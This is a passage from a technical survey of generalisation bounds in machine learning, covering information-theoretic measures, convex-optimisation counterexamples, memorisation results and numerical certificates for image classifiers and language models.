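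If only the first coordinate affects the loss, we can measure distance along that coordinate alone, and the other d − 1 do not affect the bound. As with unequal noise, this works only if we know which directions to ignore. In a neural network, small movements in many weights can add up. If knowing one example shifted each of Inception's 1.65 million weights by 0.0001, the distance would be 0.13. L can also be very large for a deep network. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and colleagues acknowledge that the Wasserstein distance is hard to estimate, and their numerical example is the Gaussian average.

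He and colleagues also apply the Wasserstein distance to layers. Later layers can stretch distances, so the bound need not fall with depth. They call the layer where the bound is smallest the generalisation funnel. In simulated networks with ten layers of two units each, they placed the funnel at layer 3, 5 or 7 by choosing how strongly the layers shrank their inputs. The simulations show that the funnel can lie at different depths, but they don't show where it lies in a trained network.

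### Kernelised Rényi entropy

Dong, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Generalization Ability of Deep Learning Algorithms*, replace I(W;S) with a smoothed version that averages the logarithm of the probability density over nearby points and can be estimated from the distances between pairs of samples. The generalisation bound needs an extra term to account for the smoothing. This term depends on the unknown density and vanishes as the width of the smoothing kernel goes to zero.

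With m samples, the guaranteed estimation error falls as m^(−1/3) and does not depend explicitly on the dimension d. But it contains a constant that, for a Gaussian kernel of width s, equals (√π·s)^(−d), or about 33 million when s = 0.1 and d = 10. A narrow kernel therefore makes the extra term small but the estimation error much larger. In practice, Dong, Gong and colleagues choose the width from the distances between samples.

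They applied their method to fully connected and convolutional deep networks trained with SGLD. The best earlier bound was 100 to 1,000 times larger than the true gap. They estimated the information directly and found that much of the excess came from replacing it with the variance of the gradient. This step treats the gradient's variation as spread evenly over all the coordinates, but the coordinates are correlated. In the earlier SGLD example with 10,000 parameters, the limit was 49.8 nats per step. If all of the gradient's variation were in one direction, the limit would be ½ log 101, or 2.3 nats. Accounting for the correlations made their bounds about five times tighter, but they are still well above the true gap.

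### L_p correlation

*Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued L_p Correlation V_α* (Momeni Hamaneh, Mojahedian and Yassaee, 2026) bounds the expected gap using a family of measures V_α with an adjustable order α ≥ 1. Here p(w|S) is the probability density of weights w given the training set S, and p(w) is its average over training sets. V_α is computed by averaging |p(w|S)/p(w) − 1|^α over S for each w, taking the α-th root, and averaging the result over w. The expected gap is at most V_α times a measure of how far the training loss of fixed weights deviates from their population loss. This second factor is the largest possible deviation at α = 1, the standard deviation at α = 2, and the average absolute deviation as α goes to infinity.

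The earlier example with three coin flips shows the effect of α. For the algorithm that picks the majority side, V_α is 1 for every α. The bound is 0.5 at α = 1, 0.29 at α = 2 and 0.25 in the limit of infinite α, which equals the true gap. The mutual-information bound was 0.34. Orders above 2 also allow losses with infinite variance if a lower moment is finite, but the second factor then shrinks only as n^(−1/α).

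In high dimensions V_α can be much larger than the corresponding information term. One example is the sample average of Gaussian points with noise of variance 1/n added to each coordinate. The information is 0.35 nats per coordinate, so √(2I) is 8.3 for d = 100. The α = 2 bound replaces this factor with V_2, which is about 3^(d/4), or 8 × 10^11. Momeni Hamaneh and colleagues also found in experiments with Bayesian linear regression that the α = 2 bound became worse as the dimension increased, and that adjusting α could help considerably.

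For neural networks, they therefore measure the dependence between coin flips and losses in a supersample. They used the same kinds of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks as the earlier studies, and for classification error most versions of the bound were close to the true gap. This partly follows from the definition, because at α = 1 the measure for a single 0–1 loss is the absolute difference between the error probabilities on training and ghost examples. For a fair coin, the two possible deviations have the same size, so every α gives the same value. The network experiments therefore do not test the choice of α, and they still require held-out examples.

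## Convex problems in which accurate learners must carry much information, and the replies

The methods described so far remove the parameter count d from the bounds for some algorithms but not for others. A better measure of information might work for every algorithm that generalises well. Researchers have tested this idea on stochastic convex optimisation, where the problems are simple enough for proofs to settle the question, and found that most existing measures fail.

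### Why convex problems are a good test

In stochastic convex optimisation, the loss on each example is a convex function of the weights, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. The usual version keeps the weights inside a ball of radius R and assumes that the losses at any two weight vectors differ by at most L times the distance between them. A learner's excess loss is its population loss minus the lowest population loss in the ball.

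Some algorithms, including gradient descent, reach an excess loss of order LR/√n for any d, and no learner can beat this rate on the class as a whole. With n² steps of size R/(L·n^1.5), gradient descent has a generalisation gap of at most 8LR/√n. If L = R = 1, 6,400 examples are enough to keep the gap at or below 0.1, even with a billion parameters. The proof uses uniform stability, which here means that replacing one training example barely changes the final weights.

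Livni (2024), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, points out that other algorithms can overfit unless n is of order d, including some versions of gradient descent and learners that only minimise the training loss. As in an overparameterised network, the weights have enough freedom to overfit, and the choice of algorithm prevents it. The information that the weights carry about the training data also depends on the algorithm, so it looks like the right quantity to use. If it explains why the good algorithms succeed, bounds based on it should shrink like 1/√n for any d.

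### Accuracy requires information in every coordinate

Livni's counterexample resembles the Gaussian mean problem. Each coordinate of an example z is either +1/√d or −1/√d, chosen by flipping that coordinate's own biased coin, so every example has length 1. The loss of weights w is ‖w − z‖², the best weights are the true mean, and the excess loss is the squared distance from w to that mean.

Let m be the number of examples that a learner needs to reach an expected excess loss of ε on every distribution, with ε below 1/54. Then for some distribution of this kind, apart from constants and logarithms,

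I(W;S) ≥ Σ I(W;Z_i) ≥ d/(ε⁵m⁶).

The middle term shows that measuring information one example at a time does not help.

The proof uses a fingerprinting lemma, which grew out of methods for tracing pirated copies of digital files. The lemma applies to one coordinate, with its values rescaled to ±1 and their average p drawn uniformly between −1/3 and 1/3. A learner that ignores the data and always guesses p = 0 has a mean squared error of 1/27. The lemma gives a lower bound of 1/27 on the sum of an estimate's mean squared error and a weighted correlation between its error and the chance surplus of +1s in the sample. So if the mean squared error is below 1/54, the correlation must be at least 1/54. The correlation arises because the learner cannot tell a real shift in p from a chance surplus of +1s, and so has to respond to both.

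Livni then shows that correlated variables must share information. If X has mean zero and lies between −1 and 1, Y has a mean square of at most 1, and the mean of XY is β, then I(X;Y) is at least β⁴/8. This lower bound is small for each coordinate, but the coordinates are independent, so the total is proportional to d. In the Gaussian mean problem, a noisy sample average had to keep at least 0.35 nats per coordinate to stay accurate. Livni's theorem extends the conclusion from learners that add one kind of noise to every accurate learner, though with a weaker lower bound.

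For a learner with the 1/√n rate, the theorem gives information of at least d/n^3.5, so the input-output bound is at least of order √d/n^2.25. By this formula, the bound exceeds 1/√n only when d is above about n^3.5, although Livni describes it as exceeding the true excess loss when d is much larger than n. The constant in the proof is about 3 × 10⁻²⁹, so the theorem shows how the information grows but not how large it is in practice.

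The result is stronger for learners that come very close to minimising the training loss. On this problem their excess loss is of order 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, but Livni reports that the information bound can be no better than about √(d/n). Classical theory gives the same bound for any algorithm by covering the ball with a grid, without measuring information. Restricting the weights to a suitable grid limits the information to order d log n, which still grows with d, so excessive numerical precision is not the cause here, although it was for threshold classifiers.

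### Gradient descent can reveal its whole training set

Livni's theorem does not show how many examples the weights reveal, because a single example can contain up to d bits. CMI is at most log 2 nats per example, which avoids this ambiguity. In *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues showed that CMI also fails for gradient descent. They first adapted the bounds to this setting, showing that the generalisation gap is at most LR√(2I(W;S)/n) and at most LR√(8·CMI/n). They then found a case where both bounds are within a factor of two of the true gap, so better constants would not help much.

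The simpler of the two constructions has d = 2n² equally likely possible examples, each a vector of length 1 along its own coordinate axis. The loss is minus the inner product of the weights and the example, and the weights must have length at most 1. Gradient descent starts at zero and adds a small multiple of every training example at each step. If the n training examples are all different, the final weights are 1/√n in the coordinates of those examples and zero everywhere else.

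With probability about 37%, the 2n supersample examples are all different, and an observer can then work out every coin flip from the weights. The losses also reveal the flips, because the loss is −1/√n on a training example and 0 on a ghost example. CMI, its single-flip version and evaluated CMI are therefore all of order n, and none of their bounds shrinks with more data. The true gap is about 1/√n, or 0.01 for 10,000 examples. Each training example leaves a small trace that is easy to detect, so CMI is large even though the gap, which depends on the trace's size, is small.

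Their other construction shows that adding Gaussian noise in the analysis does not solve the problem. Each example is a string of d fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, with d = 1.5n²·2ⁿ. For n = 20, this is 629 million coordinates, and about 600 of them will be 0 in all 20 training examples by chance. The loss contains a term that pushes the largest positive weight down and another that pulls a weight back towards zero whenever the example has a 1 in the corresponding coordinate. Nothing pulls back the weights of the all-zero coordinates, so they differ visibly from the rest. The difference reveals the training set, because a ghost example will almost certainly have a 1 in at least one of those coordinates.

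Noise would have to affect a huge number of coordinates to hide the pattern, and even slight noise in each would move the weights far in total. The loss stays nearly unchanged only if the noise variance is of order 1/d or less, which is too small to hide the pattern. The information term and the penalty for the noise are therefore never both small, even if the analyst knows the full data distribution when choosing the noise level. PAC-Bayes bounds fail here in the same way. Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues used the average learned distribution as the reference, which is the best choice on average, and left open whether another choice could give a better high-probability bound.

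### Every efficient learner reveals many examples

These results might mean only that gradient descent retains more information about its training data than it needs to. In the construction with unit vectors, a learner that ignores the data and returns zero is within 1/n of the lowest possible loss. A learner can also limit its CMI by training on only √n of its n examples, which gives a bound that shrinks as n^(−1/4). Livni asked whether any learner could reach the 1/√n rate with a CMI of smaller order than √n.

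In *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) proved that, when d is large enough, every learner that reaches an excess loss of ε has a CMI of at least order 1/ε² on some distribution. They kept Livni's examples but changed the loss to minus the inner product of w and z. The most efficient learners need only about 1/ε² examples, so their CMI is of order n and the bound does not shrink as n grows. Adding ½‖w‖² to the loss makes it curve upward in every direction. About 1/ε examples are then enough, but CMI must also be at least of order 1/ε. The same lower bounds hold when CMI is measured one coin flip at a time.

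The proof starts from the fact that accurate weights must point roughly along the unknown mean. A fingerprinting lemma then implies, in simplified form, that the weights' inner products with the training examples must sum to at least about 1/ε. In high dimensions the examples are almost perpendicular to one another. If weights of length 1 point equally towards q perpendicular examples, the inner product with each is 1/√q and the total is √q, which is the largest possible. The total can therefore reach 1/ε only if q is at least 1/ε², or 400 examples for ε = 0.05. Ghost examples have inner products of only about 1/√d with the weights, so when d is large enough an observer can separate the two groups with a threshold.

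A learner with more data than it needs can match this limit by training on about 1/ε² examples and ignoring the rest. The CMI bound then falls to ε once n reaches about 1/ε⁴. Up to constants, this takes 10,000 examples for ε = 0.1, although 100 are enough to learn. The result also means that no efficient learner can keep its CMI low on every distribution by depending on only a few training examples, as a support vector machine sometimes can. The number of examples that determine the weights must grow almost in proportion to n.

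### How many parameters the proofs need

All these proofs require d to grow much faster than n. The 2024 conference version by Attias and colleagues requires d to be at least of order n⁴ log n. Their revised preprint of July 2024 lowers this to n² log n by using a sharper estimate based on random matrices. The table omits unknown constants and uses CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images for comparison.

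| Result | Learners it covers | Required d | d for n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livni, for the bound to exceed 1/√n | All with the 1/√n rate | n^3.5 | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, unit vectors | Gradient descent | 2n² | 5 × 10⁹ |
| Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, with Gaussian noise | Gradient descent | 1.5n²·2ⁿ | about 10^15,061 |
| Attias and colleagues, revised preprint | All efficient learners | n² log n | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
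| Attias and colleagues, published version | All efficient learners | n⁴ log n | 7 × 10¹⁹ |

The Inception network of Zhang and colleagues has 1.65 million parameters, far fewer than any figure in the last column. But a learner can carry much information about its training data with far fewer parameters than those figures. In the Gaussian mean problem, 33 parameters per example were enough for the sample average to reveal almost every coin flip. The proofs require more parameters because they use special constructions or have to cover every learner, including those designed to hide their training data.

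### Replies based on stability and nearby learners

Wang and Mao answered the gradient-descent counterexamples in *Sample-Conditioned Hypothesis Stability Sharpens Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2023). They compare the trained weights with those the same algorithm would return if one training example were replaced. In the simplest case, their bound multiplies the square root of the information by β, the most that the replacement can change the loss. A coin flip contains at most log 2 nats of information, so even if the weights reveal every flip, the bound is only a constant times β. For suitably tuned gradient descent, β is of order 1/√n, which gives the correct rate.

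However, stability alone gives this rate. Let W′ be the weights learned when a fresh example replaces Z_i. Since W′ is independent of Z_i, its expected loss on Z_i equals the expected population loss. The expected gap is therefore the average difference between the losses of W′ and W on Z_i, which is at most β. Including the information can improve this bound when the weights reveal little, but in the counterexamples they reveal almost everything.

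Peng and colleagues (2026) also recovered the 1/√n rate for gradient descent on convex problems, using the construction they applied to SGD. In the convex result the information term vanishes, so the whole bound comes from the penalty for shifting the weights. Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues had warned that this kind of argument can reduce to saying that the generalisation gap equals itself, as it nearly did for SGD with the largest shifts. The argument is useful only if one can bound the penalty in some other way, and the generalisation bound then depends entirely on that step.

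### Reducing the weights to one noisy number

Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, gave a reply that does use CMI. They project the weights onto k random directions, add noise, and map the result back to d dimensions. Their bound on the original learner's gap is

√(2Δ·CMI/n) + ε,

averaged over the random directions and the supersample. CMI is now the information in the k noisy numbers, Δ is the average squared difference between the surrogate's losses on the two examples in a pair, and ε is the most by which the original gap can exceed the surrogate's gap on average. For the counterexample of Attias and colleagues, they show that a single direction is enough to give a bound of 8LR/√n, for any d, any data distribution and any learner whose weights stay in the ball. The bound also covers their version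 with ½‖w‖² and, apart from a constant factor, Livni's squared distance, because terms that depend only on w or only on z do not affect the expected gap.

A simplified version with L = R = 1 shows why this works:

1. Draw a vector θ of d independent standard Gaussian numbers without looking at the data, and take its inner product with W. The result is a single number.
2. Replace this number with 1 if it is above 1, or with −1 if it is below −1. Then add noise drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5.
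3. Multiply θ by the noisy number to get the surrogate's d weights.

The noisy number lies in an interval of length 3, and the noise alone covers an interval of length 1. So, given θ, the number can carry at most log 3 ≈ 1.10 nats about the coin flips, for any n and d. The examples have length at most 1, so Δ is also bounded on average, and the first term is at most about 3.1/√n.

The second term is small because the loss is linear. Multiplying θ by its inner product with W gives exactly W when averaged over θ, and the noise averages to zero, so neither the projection nor the noise changes the average loss on any example. Only the limits at −1 and 1 change the average gap, by at most 0.39/√n. The total is about 3.5/√n.

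### How much of the work information does

The figure of 0.39/√n depends on how close the average of n training examples is to the true mean. If the examples have length at most 1, this distance is typically at most 1/√n in any number of dimensions. For this loss, the generalisation gap is exactly the inner product of W with the difference between the two means. W has length at most 1, so the expected gap is at most 1/√n. This bound is tighter than the one from projection, and it applies to all weights in the ball at once, including those that memorise the training set.

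Livni acknowledges that the squared-distance example has a dimension-free bound of this kind, and uses it to argue against information-theoretic bounds. The argument is that they fail on one of the simplest convex problems, so any extra assumption that makes them work would have to exclude a problem that classical theory handles easily. The projected bound answers this objection well by showing that CMI can give the right rate there, but it does not show that low information is why these learners generalise.

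The counterexample with Gaussian noise is a more serious test, because no such bound holds for all weights in the ball. A weight vector that is −1 in one of the all-zero coordinates and 0 elsewhere has a training loss of zero but a population loss of about 1/2. Gradient descent does not reach such weights, because its final weights lie within a distance of order 1/√n from zero. Replacing them with zero therefore changes the loss on any example by only that order. The zero vector contains no information about the training data, so it is a much better surrogate than weights with Gaussian noise. Here too, the size of the gap depends on how far the weights moved, not on how much information they contain about the training data.

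Sefidgaran and colleagues also consider losses that need not be convex. These losses depend on the weights w through a single inner product between w and a fixed set of features of the example, plus any term that depends only on w. With about √n random directions, their bound is of order n^(−1/4), whereas they note that a classical argument using Rademacher complexity seems to give 1/√n. For 50,000 examples, ignoring constants, these rates are 0.067 and 0.0045. They suggest that a finer analysis might close the gap.

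### In what sense memorisation is necessary

Attias and colleagues also use the information in the weights to build a membership inference attack, in which the adversary sees the weights and knows the data distribution. When n is the optimal sample size and d is large enough, an efficient adversary can recognise on the order of 1/ε² training examples with constant probability, while the chance that it wrongly flags any of n fresh examples can be made as small as desired. Every learner that uses its data efficiently therefore memorises a constant fraction of its training set on some distribution. Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues (2025), in *On Traceability in ℓ_p Stochastic Convex Optimization*, found the same for other norms on the weights, once the excess loss is below a certain threshold.

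Sefidgaran and colleagues reply that memorisation is not necessary for good generalisation. For the same linear loss, they turn any learner into a surrogate whose average generalisation gap differs from the original learner's by at most order n^(−r), where r can be any positive number. The surrogate uses 500r·log n random directions, so its CMI grows much more slowly than n. No adversary can then reliably recognise a constant fraction of the training examples without also mistaking fresh examples for training ones, even when given the random directions.

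The two results are compatible because the surrogate's weight vector does not stay in the ball. Its squared length grows roughly as d/k, where k is the number of directions. For n = 50,000, r = 1 and d = n² log n, the surrogate uses about 5,400 directions and its weight vector is roughly 2,200 times as long as the original. Sefidgaran and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the proofs by Attias and colleagues require bounded weights.

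This condition matters because a linear loss has no minimum outside the ball, so a learner whose weights point even slightly in the right direction can keep reducing its loss by making them longer. Shrinking the surrogate's weights to fit inside the ball would make their inner product with the true mean about 2,200 times smaller, and the surrogate would no longer be accurate. Attias and colleagues also prove their CMI result for learners that may leave the ball, but they change the loss so that it rises with distance from the ball. The surrogate's loss would then be very large.

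A learner can have a small generalisation gap without memorising anything, for example by ignoring its data. On some distributions in very high dimensions, however, a learner must memorise if it is to be accurate, keep its weights bounded and use as few examples as possible. This requirement is much weaker when data is plentiful, because a learner can train on about 1/ε² examples and ignore the rest. The distribution in the theorem can also depend on the learner, so the theorem does not identify a single dataset that every accurate learner has to memorise.

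### What carries over to neural networks

The lower bounds show that no general theorem can give the right rate for every good learner using only the mutual information or CMI of its weights. A theory of neural networks broad enough to include these convex problems would also have to use something else, such as stability, the size of the loss differences, or a surrogate suited to the problem.

These results do not show that the information must be large for a particular network trained on real images. The hard distributions have an independent unknown bias in each of their d coordinates, so the learner has something new to learn in every direction. Natural images have much more structure, and many directions in a network's weight space hardly affect its output. The failure of evaluated CMI also depends on a real-valued loss, where a difference of 1/√n is enough to identify a training example.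 Classification error hides such small differences, and the loss-based bounds measured on image classifiers were much closer to the true generalisation gap.

Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues say their results cast doubt on using equal Gaussian noise in every direction to analyse deep networks. That doubt is reasonable, because experiments on networks have found the same conflict between hiding information and preserving the loss. But the proof behind their results needs exponentially many parameters and does not cover noise that is larger in flat directions.

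The replies are just as hard to transfer to neural networks. Random projection preserves the average loss only because the loss is linear in the weights, and the non-convex extension requires fixed features. That extension could apply to a single-output final layer trained on top of a frozen network, but not to a network that learns its features. Stability bounds do not need a linear loss, but the guarantee for gradient descent relies on convexity. A network that can fit random labels may also change a lot when one training example changes.

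## What the bounds tell us about large networks in practice

A generalisation bound can certify a network, by guaranteeing a limit on its error on new data, or it can help to explain why the network generalises. Some bounds do one of these jobs well and are useless for the other, so it helps to judge them by four separate tests:

1. Size: the bound is not vacuous.
2. Tracking: the bound rises and falls with the true gap when the training changes.
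3. Independence: one can compute the bound without extra data that would measure the gap directly.
4. Explanation: the bound traces the gap to properties of the data, the architecture or the algorithm.

| Method | Size | Tracking | Independence | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information in the weights, ordinary training | No usable number | Unknown | No, needs many training sets | Only in principle |
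| Coin flips revealed by the weights (CMI) | Only with extra structure, such as a small VC dimension | Unknown for ordinary training | No, unless theory limits the CMI | For simple classes and for models that depend on few examples |
| Coin flips revealed by losses or predictions | Yes, for image classifiers | Yes, even with random labels | No, needs as many extra labelled examples as training examples | Very little |
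| Noise added during training | Yes, for small networks | Poor, loosest where the gap is smallest | Yes, in some versions | Partly, through the gradients |
| Noise added only in the analysis of SGD | Yes, a few per cent above the gap in the newest version | Good in the newest version, wrong for batch size in an older one | No, the newest version needs held-out gradients | Partly, through flatness |
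| Training in a subspace, with a code length | Yes, for small networks | Partly | Yes | Partly: a short description exists, but not why |
| Layers, chaining and Wasserstein distance | No result for a deep network trained on real data | Unknown | Unknown | Suggestive |

No method passes all four tests. The two methods that use held-out data give the tightest bounds, and code lengths are the best option without it. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) rates the main families of bounds similarly. It lists information-theoretic bounds as computable and non-vacuous, but says they need extra labelled data. It adds that CMI bounds either hold only on average or limit the error on the ghost half of the supersample instead of the population error.

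### What an ordinary test set gives

Suppose we hold out m labelled examples and evaluate the trained network on them once. The network does not depend on these examples, so its test error is an average of m independent terms, each 0 or 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

population error ≤ test error + √(log(1/δ)/(2m)).

For 10,000 test examples and 95% confidence, log(1/δ) is log 20, or 2.996. Dividing this by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0122. With 95% confidence, the population error is then at most about 1.2 percentage points above the test error, for any architecture, training method or number of parameters.

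The test-set bound is hard to beat. A code-length bound at the same confidence adds √((C + log 20)/(2n)) to the training error, where C is the length of the network's description in nats and n is the number of training examples. With 50,000 training examples, C would have to be about 12 nats, or 17 bits, to match the test set. The shortest code in the earlier subspace example was 1,287 nats long. The loss-based bounds compare even less well, because they use labelled ghost examples that could serve as a test set. In the largest CIFAR-10 experiment, the 20,000 ghost images could have been used to estimate one trained network's error to within 0.9 points, while the bound was 11 points above the true generalisation gap.

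Frey, Zhu and Gastpar (2026) point out in *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* that using a test set has drawbacks. It usually leaves fewer examples for training, and anyone who adjusts the algorithm after seeing the test results strictly needs a new test set. Choosing the best of 1,000 networks that were all fixed in advance adds log 1,000 to the formula, which raises the margin only from 1.2 to 2.2 points. But the formula doesn't hold if each result influences the design of the next network, because the networks are then no longer fixed in advance. Russo and Zou started from this problem of data exploration.

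Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, distinguish generalisation bounds from validation sets. A validation set measures one network after training and gives little insight into why it generalises. A good bound would, like a scientific theory, predict how algorithms behave in many conditions and guide the design of new ones. By that standard, how well a bound tracks and explains generalisation matters more than how small it is.

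### Which measures follow the gap

Researchers have tested many generalisation measures by varying how networks are trained and checking whether each measure changes with the generalisation gap. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks and found that some failed surprisingly badly. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tests whether a measure can predict which of two networks has the smaller generalisation error. Such a comparison assesses only the ranking, so a bound of 4,000% can pass if it falls whenever the gap falls.

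Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many measures calculated from trained weights are fragile: small changes to training can alter them drastically while the test error hardly changes. One of their examples is the path norm, which combines the sizes of the weights along every route through a network. They trained ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST with between 100 and 50,000 images. With SGD and momentum, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. When they switched to the Adam optimiser at the same learning rate, the norm dropped to around 0.1 and both rose and fell as the training set grew. Reducing Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 brought it back above 100,000.

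A leading PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to such settings, but it gave almost the same values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, although the networks' errors on the three datasets clearly differed. Zhang and Louis also judge the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues to be fragile, even though they are tight.

The measure that did best in these tests is a PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability P that a network with random weights would fit the whole training set. If P is e^−1000 for 10,000 examples, the bound on the error is roughly 1 − exp(−1,000/10,000), or 9.5%. Random labels are much harder to fit by chance, so P falls and the bound rises. In the experiments, the bound was tight, ranked the three datasets correctly and followed the improvement with more data. But because it does not use the trained weights, it is the same for every optimiser and cannot explain why one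 way of training generalises better than another. Zhang and Louis also note that their method of calculating it cannot capture feature learning.

The loss-based information bounds also depend only on what the network does with examples, which is probably an important reason why they too track the generalisation gap better than weight-based measures do. Unlike this measure, they respond to the choice of optimiser, but only because they use measurements of its effect on new data.

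### Certificates for language models and image classifiers

The first useful generalisation bounds for deep networks came from PAC-Bayes theory. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) trained a distribution over a network's weights to make the bound small. Lotfi and colleagues based their bounds on code lengths in 2022 and extended this approach to language model pretraining in 2024. These bounds apply to a randomised or compressed network, which may behave differently from the one people would otherwise use.

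The same is true of a recent bound for a model with 4 billion parameters. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen3.5-4B on tasks whose answers a program can check. They first trained a teacher model with few restrictions, then trained a student with far fewer adjustable numbers to imitate it, and rounded the student's numbers to five levels. The code used in the bound describes only the student's final changes to the original model, so neither the original 4 billion parameters nor the teacher adds to its length.

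The experiments used between 439,000 and 2.5 million prompts in each of four areas: mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. With 95% confidence, the student's accuracy on new prompts is at most 6 to 11 percentage points below its measured accuracy. This lower bound is 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy, but the bound does not cover the teacher.

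The size of the guarantee depends mainly on the code length and the number of prompts. For example, a code of 5,000 bits would lower the guaranteed accuracy by about 7 points with the 456,285 mathematics prompts, and by about 3 points with the 2.5 million database prompts. Estimating the training accuracy from a sample of 4,096 prompts lowers it by another 2.2 points. If those 4,096 prompts, less than 1% of the mathematics data, had been held out of training, they could have been used to certify the accuracy of both the student and the teacher to within 1.9 points.

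The bound is therefore a worse certificate than a small test set. It is more interesting as evidence about learning, because it shows that a very short update can account for most of the improvement. It does not explain how the original model acquired the abilities that make such a short update sufficient. The theorem also assumes that the original model is independent of the prompts. Several of the datasets are public, so some prompts may have been in the pretraining data, in which case the guarantee would not strictly apply.

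A prompt can take much less information to describe than an update to the weights. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, searched for prompts that make Gemini 2.0 Flash recognise hate speech in online comments. A prompt's code length is minus the logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to it, so natural wording has a short code. The best result came from "Is this hate speech?", which took 17.4 nats when the language model first received a description of the task. With at most 160 comments and 90% confidence, the bound on the error was 46.8%, compared with a test error of 11.2%. A long prompt chosen only for its accuracy took 83.3 nats. Its bound was above 100%, and its test error was also higher, at 14.1%.

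This bound certifies the prompt for a fixed model. Any guarantee from so few examples is remarkable, but this one is still loose. If 160 new comments gave the same 11.2% error, Hoeffding's inequality would give an upper limit of 19.7%.

Bazinet and colleagues certify the original network without changing it. They train a second network, the surrogate, that is simple enough to have a good bound of its own. The original can make a mistake only if the surrogate also makes one or if the two networks disagree. Therefore

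error of the original ≤ error of the surrogate + rate of disagreement.

One can measure the disagreement between a network and its surrogate on unlabelled images, which are often much cheaper to collect than labelled ones. For ResNet18, which has about 11 million parameters and a test error of 5.8% on CIFAR-10, this approach gave a bound of 35.1% with a compressed surrogate. About 20 points of that came from the bound on the surrogate and 15 from disagreement. A PAC-Bayes surrogate gave a bound of 28.1%.

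Both surrogates were trained on at least half of the training images before the stage that the bound counts. What the compressed surrogate then learned from the rest could be described in only 0.03 kilobytes, and Bazinet and colleagues report that this stage improved it only slightly, if at all. The PAC-Bayes surrogate moved just 1.6 nats from its starting point. The remaining images therefore served almost as a labelled test set for a network trained on the others. The paper's tightest bound, 17.4%, explicitly uses a test set for its surrogate. If the roughly 9,000 images set aside for measuring disagreement had labels, they could be used to bound the original network's error directly, at about 7.4% with the same 99% confidence.

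They also certified two language models, DistilBERT (about 66 million parameters) and GPT-2 (about 124 million), that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative.

| Source | What the bound certifies | Measured on test data or, for Qwen, on training prompts | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Compressed update to Qwen3.5-4B | Student's accuracy | 6–11 points lower |
| Madras and colleagues | A prompt for Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.2% error | At most 46.8% error |
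| Bazinet and colleagues | Unmodified ResNet18, through a PAC-Bayes surrogate | 5.8% error | At most 28.1% error |
| Bazinet and colleagues | Unmodified DistilBERT, through a compressed surrogate | Loss of 0.012 | Loss of at most 0.059 |
| Bazinet and colleagues | Unmodified GPT-2, through a compressed surrogate | Loss of 0.010 | Loss of at most 0.152 |

The loss in the last two rows cannot exceed 0.18, so the bound for GPT-2 is only just informative. The surrogate for GPT-2 was also less accurate than the one for DistilBERT, which suggests that good surrogates are harder to find for larger networks.

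### Why no bound is tight everywhere

Some of this looseness is unavoidable. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, studied uniform bounds, which cover every model in a set at once. Making the set smaller usually tightens these bounds, but they remained too loose even when the set included only the models that the algorithm would return from typical training sets.

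A simplified version of their linear example shows why. Each of 1,000 training examples has one coordinate equal to its label, +1 or −1, and 100,000 coordinates of Gaussian noise with variance 0.02. The learner multiplies each example by its label and averages the results. It then classifies an example by the sign of its inner product with this average. On a new example, the label coordinate contributes 1 in the right direction and the noise contributes 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so mistakes are extremely rare.

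On a training example, the noise contributes about 2, because the example's own noise is part of the average. Reversing the noise in every training example while keeping the labels changes the classifier's score from about 1 + 2 to about 1 − 2, so it gets all 1,000 altered examples wrong. The altered training set is as likely to be drawn as the original, so a uniform bound that works in both directions has to cover this combination of classifier and dataset, on which the two errors differ by almost 100 percentage points.

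Information-theoretic bounds average over the training sets and weights that actually occur together, so the altered dataset does not affect them. Their size depends on whether they measure information in the trained weights or in the classification errors. The CMI bound uses the weights, from which nearly every coin flip in a supersample can be recovered, as in the Gaussian mean problem, so it is vacuous. The loss-based bound is close to zero because the classifier is right on both training and ghost examples, and its errors therefore contain almost no information about the coin flips.

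Gastpar and colleagues prove a limit on the accuracy of any bound, uniform or not, calculated from only the training set and the learned model. Suppose there are 1,000 images with two possible labels, the model class can label them in every possible way, and the training set covers 500 of them. An algorithm returns a particular labelling, h, whenever h fits the training set. If h is correct on every image, the population error is zero. If h fits the 500 training labels by luck and is wrong on half of the remaining images, the error is 25%. The training set and the learned model are the same in both cases, so any formula based only on them gives the same answer and must be wrong by at least 12.5 percentage points in one case.

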